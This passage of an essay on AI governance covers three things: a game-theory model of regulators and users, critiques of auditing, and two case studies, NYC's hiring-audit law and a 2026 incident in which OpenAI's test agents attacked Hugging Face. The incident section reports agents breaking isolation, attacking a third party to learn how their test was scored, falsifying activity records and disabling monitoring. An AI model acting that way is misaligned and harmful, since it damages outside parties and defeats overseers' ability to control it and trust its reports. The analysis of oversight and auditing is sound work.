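A regulator is better off not enforcing the rules, whatever developers do, so developers face no punishment and save money by ignoring safety. Harsher penalties don't help, because no regulator has a reason to impose them. Users keep using AI if ε is positive and abandon it if ε is negative.

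Now suppose the government pays a regulator 2 for each unsafe developer it catches. Catching one is then worth 5 in total, more than the 4 a regulator gets for doing nothing. But this leads to a cycle:

1. Many developers are unsafe, so regulators earn rewards by enforcing the rules.
2. Developers become safe to avoid punishment.
3. Regulators find few offenders, so enforcement no longer pays and they stop.
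4. Developers notice and become unsafe again.

With these numbers and everyone using AI, regulators do better by enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The bounties that *Both eyes open* rejected have the same weakness.

Users may keep trusting AI throughout the cycle if unsafe AI is still useful to them. If it harms them, trust can fall too. With ε = −1, users benefit from AI only while more than half of developers are safe. Once users abandon AI, regulators lose their funding and have no unsafe developers to catch, and developers have no customers to cover the cost of safety. The game can then get stuck in a state where users don't trust AI, regulators don't enforce rules and developers don't make their AI safe.

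The paper's better solution is for users to trust AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. If all users do this, a regulator that enforces the rules earns 3.5 even when every developer is safe, while one that doesn't earns nothing because nobody uses the AI it oversees. Regulators then have a reason to keep checking after the offenders disappear, which breaks the cycle.

Regulators can have a reason to enforce rules even if some users don't distinguish good regulators from bad ones. The paper's conditional users either trust good regulators or avoid AI, but suppose some people trusted any regulator. When all developers are safe, a regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5 per user but loses 4 for each discerning user, so it would do better to enforce as long as more than one user in eight was discerning. This supports the hope that an informed minority can protect everyone else, provided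 its members can tell which regulators are good.

Discerning users cannot make a system work if enforcement is too expensive. If enforcement costs regulators 5 and brings in only 4, they lose money even when everyone trusts them. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend public investment in the ability to test AI, or subsidies for promising evaluators.

### What the game leaves out

The model can show whether a set of incentives is consistent, but not how many people are discerning or what reputation a particular regulator will have. Its numbers are illustrative, and at least one claim in the paper needs correcting. In the high-risk case with rewards, the paper lists trust and safety without enforcement as a stable outcome, but by its own equations a developer in that situation would gain by cutting corners, so the outcome could not last.

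A more serious problem is that people in the game can refuse to use AI, while most of the public can't. A rejected job applicant who distrusts the regulator doesn't reduce anyone's funding. For the mechanism to work, discerning people would need another way to reward or punish regulators, such as voting, suing, or persuading large customers to stop buying.

Developers in the game also can't choose their regulator. If they could, careful regulators might lose clients even as they gained public trust. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that companies might move to escape burdensome rules, and suggest modelling competition between regulators. Until someone models that competition with discerning users, we can learn little from the game about markets in which AI companies hire their own auditors.

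*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, extends the model by adding commentators who investigate developers or regulators and advise users. It finds that commentators can act as a kind of soft regulation if users follow good advice. Their presence makes it more plausible that users could know a regulator's reputation, but someone then has to judge whether the commentators are reliable.

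*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the three roles. The models trusted and cooperated less than the theory predicted, and conditional trust sometimes reduced cooperation. Language models are a poor substitute for the public, but the result suggests that the benefit of discerning users depends on how people learn and respond to one another.

### Checks that comfort without informing

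Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, doubts that more auditing makes people better informed. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they checked whether an organisation had systems for checking its own work. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors wanted to see. Audits could become "rituals of verification", which reassured people without establishing whether the work was good.

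Power also noticed that after a scandal that auditors missed, people tend to blame the particular auditor or demand stricter audits, and seldom ask whether auditing could have found the problem at all. If it could not, adding auditors might only repeat the ritual. Under the Illinois act, for example, three firms could each confirm that a company had followed the same weak safety plan.

There is some evidence that people find such gestures comforting. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that any form of explanation for an algorithm's recommendation strengthened people's trust. They suggest that people may respond to the effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. This finding challenges Knowles and Richards' view that explanations would do little for public trust. It also supports Power's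 argument, since a poor explanation might reassure people as much as a good one.

O'Neill, by contrast, worries that checking makes people suspicious. In the 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, she argued that constant inspection can distort professional work because people start serving the targets instead of patients or pupils. She also argued that openness alone does not stop deception. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, count O'Neill among the pessimists who expect openness to produce more scandals.

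Together, Power and O'Neill make a strong case against expecting any arrangement of auditors to earn public trust. People who trust superficial audits are making a mistake, but thorough audits will keep finding faults, which may lead people to conclude that the whole industry is untrustworthy. This dilemma is the same with one auditor or ten. A better aim might be for people to distrust the systems that deserve it.

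The experiments support Power more than the prediction of growing suspicion. People trusted a financial regulator whose work they didn't understand, and any explanation of a police algorithm reassured them. By contrast, publishing decisions and information about companies generally had no effect on trust or raised it slightly. The negative results, such as the one for data protection in Norway, were exceptions. But O'Neill was describing the effects of decades of inspection, which a ten-minute survey can't reproduce.

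Defenders of auditing can reply that audits don't have to be rituals. In Gujarat, audits reduced pollution once someone other than the audited plants chose the auditors and rechecked their work. Investors also responded more to company accounts after inspections of auditors began. Power's criticism is a good reason to test what auditors find as well as count the forms they complete, but it doesn't show that auditing is bound to fail.

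People also need auditors to know which companies to distrust, because they can't tell without evidence. Success should therefore be measured by how well people distinguish careful companies from careless ones, not by average trust alone. Suppose 70% of people in one country trust careful AI companies and 70% trust careless ones. In another, 60% trust the careful companies and 20% trust the careless ones. If each country has as many careful companies as careless ones, average trust is 70% in the first and only 40% in the second. But people in the second country are much better at telling whom to trust, and their companies have more reason to be careful.

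The experiments offer only slight evidence that people make this distinction. Participants trusted a regulator a little more if it was strict or imposed a fine, but nobody tested whether they could recognise a careful investigation. Expecting everyone to learn how would be unreasonable, just as informed consent from everybody is unattainable in energy policy, according to IGCC's *Nuclear Power Rebuilding Trust in an Audit Agenda*. But overlapping auditors could give the few people who are informed different audits to compare.

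## How AI auditing performed in two cases

Since July 2023, New York City has required yearly audits of some hiring software, and a single city agency enforces the rule. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and several bodies responded without a plan for working together. Neither case is a fair trial of polycentric governance, but both can be scored on the five tests that follow from Knowles and Richards' model: whether the checkers are recognisable, punish breaches publicly, have real power, face checks themselves and reach verdicts with a shared meaning.

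### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which score or sort job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

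The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

If the software advances 60 of 120 men and 33 of 110 women, the rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied and can keep using the software unless another law prohibits this. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

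Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

### What researchers found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

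The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. The sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

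Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld bad results. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

Employers had a good reason to do this. Maximum fines for one violation add up to $547,500 over a year, while publishing a bad ratio could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that would cost much more. The city required disclosure, but no federal body had promised to protect employers who disclosed. Conflicts like this can arise when authorities with overlapping concerns don't take one another into account.

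For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another of their own departments counted as independent. Auditors also struggled to get data from software vendors, since the law places no duty on vendors. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

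In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three of the auditors had written more than half of the reports. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the ratio is meant to compare each group with the most selected one. Auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator.

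Missing information was a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 25 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 25 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 36% (45 of 125) and their ratio to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that on this extreme assumption, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%.

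Employers showed little sign of shopping for lenient auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and nearly all 13 came from the same auditor as before. However, an employer that disliked its result could publish nothing with little risk of a fine, which was easier than finding a lenient auditor.

### A second look at the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main counts. The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test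 calls to the city's information line to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that in one of these calls, the city told the tester to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They add that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The agency therefore relied on outsiders to learn who had published an audit, and its review could not catch companies that had published nothing.

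The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, or to set up a process to find others without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

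The agency found one problem and the Comptroller found 17, which is the closest either case comes to measuring what a second checker adds. The difference suggests that a second check can find a great deal, but it may overstate the benefit. The 17 problems are only potential violations, and the Comptroller was looking for weaknesses in the agency's work. The agency had also skipped its own formal review procedure and had not consulted the city's technology office, so a more careful agency might have found most of the problems without help.

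### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July, when the company announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

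| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents begin attacking Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | 10 |
| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree on an outside investigation | 18 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports | 46 |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 81 |
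| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

Hugging Face did its own investigation and reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. OpenAI may have meant only its own customers' data, but someone who read only its statement could easily have concluded that nobody's data was involved.

### METR's investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the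 terms. METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and it reported that OpenAI had not.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a reasonable question, and the test had contributed, partly because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. But the agreement excluded the questions most relevant to blame, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had got into its systems and whether its planned fixes would work. METR had publicly called for much broader investigations of such incidents, which it said could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

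The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had shown them everything relevant. They took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another and tried to find each message's author in the records they had. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the records covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied roughly 1,200 more records, which raised coverage to over 90%.

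This is a good method for any auditor who relies on a company for evidence. It also shows how much METR's report depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators needed the larger set to learn that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own activity records. If OpenAI had refused to provide it, METR could have said that its evidence was incomplete but could not have demanded more.

Wijk and colleagues admit two other weaknesses. There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They were also aware that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of the wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. AVERI's group had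 warned that auditors might fear losing access, and here that fear had some influence even though no fee was at stake.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, one reader of the report blamed OpenAI for these limits and said investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The reader argued that if companies would not agree to this, the law should require them to submit to investigations of serious incidents.

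Even with these limits, the investigation added to what OpenAI had told the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought OpenAI's own report mostly repeated its talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, while METR's contained many new details, and he singled out the scale of the agents' activity. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had the records and might eventually have published all this without METR's investigation.

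### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

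California's most important new allegation is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). METR could not have established this, because its agreement didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI had disclosed some further problems itself. In its August talk, it said that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards since May and had kept compromising its systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Boone notes that OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

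In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Wijk and colleagues mention similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, which gives this reply some support. But OpenAI can't rebut the charge that it misled people about its own safety by pointing out that other companies have the same problem.

The state wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, about the value of the free model access that METR used. The court might count violations differently, and an order to change its testing could cost OpenAI far more.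 As of early December, the case was less than three weeks old and the state had not yet proved its allegations.

### The two cases scored

| Test | New York City's hiring audits | The response to the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognise the checkers | **Failed.** Three-quarters of test calls about hiring software never reached the enforcer. | **Partly met.** The Attorney General is an elected official, but METR is a specialist body with no public office. |
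| Someone punishes breaches publicly | **Failed.** The Comptroller found that enforcement was rare, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025. | **Not yet met.** The lawsuit is public, but there has been no penalty. |
| The enforcers have real power | **Mostly failed.** The city can fine an employer for having no audit, but this law doesn't let it stop the use of a biased tool. | **Partly met.** California could demand evidence and can ask a court for orders. METR could do neither. |
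| The enforcers face checks | **Partly met.** The Comptroller exposed the agency's weak reviews but could not make it investigate further. | **Partly met.** A court will examine the state's claims, but OpenAI controls the records that anyone would need to recheck METR's work. |
| Verdicts have a shared meaning that reflects public concerns | **Failed.** Auditors calculated the same ratio differently, and age and disability were left out. | **Failed.** METR did not judge OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI and the state disagree about whether it was at fault. |

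The recognition score for the Hugging Face case is the least certain because it is based on the kind of office each body holds, not on a survey. People can also know that an attorney general exists without knowing that this official can act against an AI company.

The scores measure whether the conditions for trust were present, not whether trust changed. Measuring a change would require polling similar groups of people with the same questions before July and after the lawsuit. The polls would need separate questions about AI companies and regulators, because a general question about "trust in AI" would mix the two.

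### One weak enforcer and several improvised ones

The improvised response did better than New York City's system, mainly because one of the bodies involved could compel evidence. It was also much faster. METR published its findings 46 days after the attack began, while the Comptroller's review of the hiring law appeared almost two and a half years after enforcement started.

METR published a detailed account five weeks before California served its subpoena, and California then obtained a figure that was outside METR's remit. The lawsuit gives the same estimate of the number of attacking agents as METR, about 700, so the state may have used METR's work, though it could have got the number from OpenAI. A single regulator with technical staff and the power to demand records could have done both jobs, but the United States had no such regulator for AI, and METR could do its work without waiting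 for one.

However, the comparison is unfair to New York City. The attack was dramatic, and the company it hit could investigate it, while a rejected job applicant can't investigate a rejection in the same way. The city had to watch thousands of employers, while California could concentrate on one company. The city's law was also the first of its kind and let employers decide whether it applied to them. A single agency with a register of hiring tools, its own technical staff and the power to ban biased tools might have done well.

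The improvised response would be hard to rely on next time. OpenAI chose to invite METR and to give it more records when the first set proved inadequate. Bonta chose to sue, and another attorney general might not have. New York City's employers are at least required to arrange an audit every year, whether or not there has been a scandal.

Neither case had a settled group of auditors checking the same thing. New York City requires only one audit of each tool a year, so its 11 auditors mostly audited different tools. After the attack, METR and California asked largely different questions, and METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. Nobody gave a second team the same records and asked it to answer METR's seven questions independently, which would have shown how much METR had missed.
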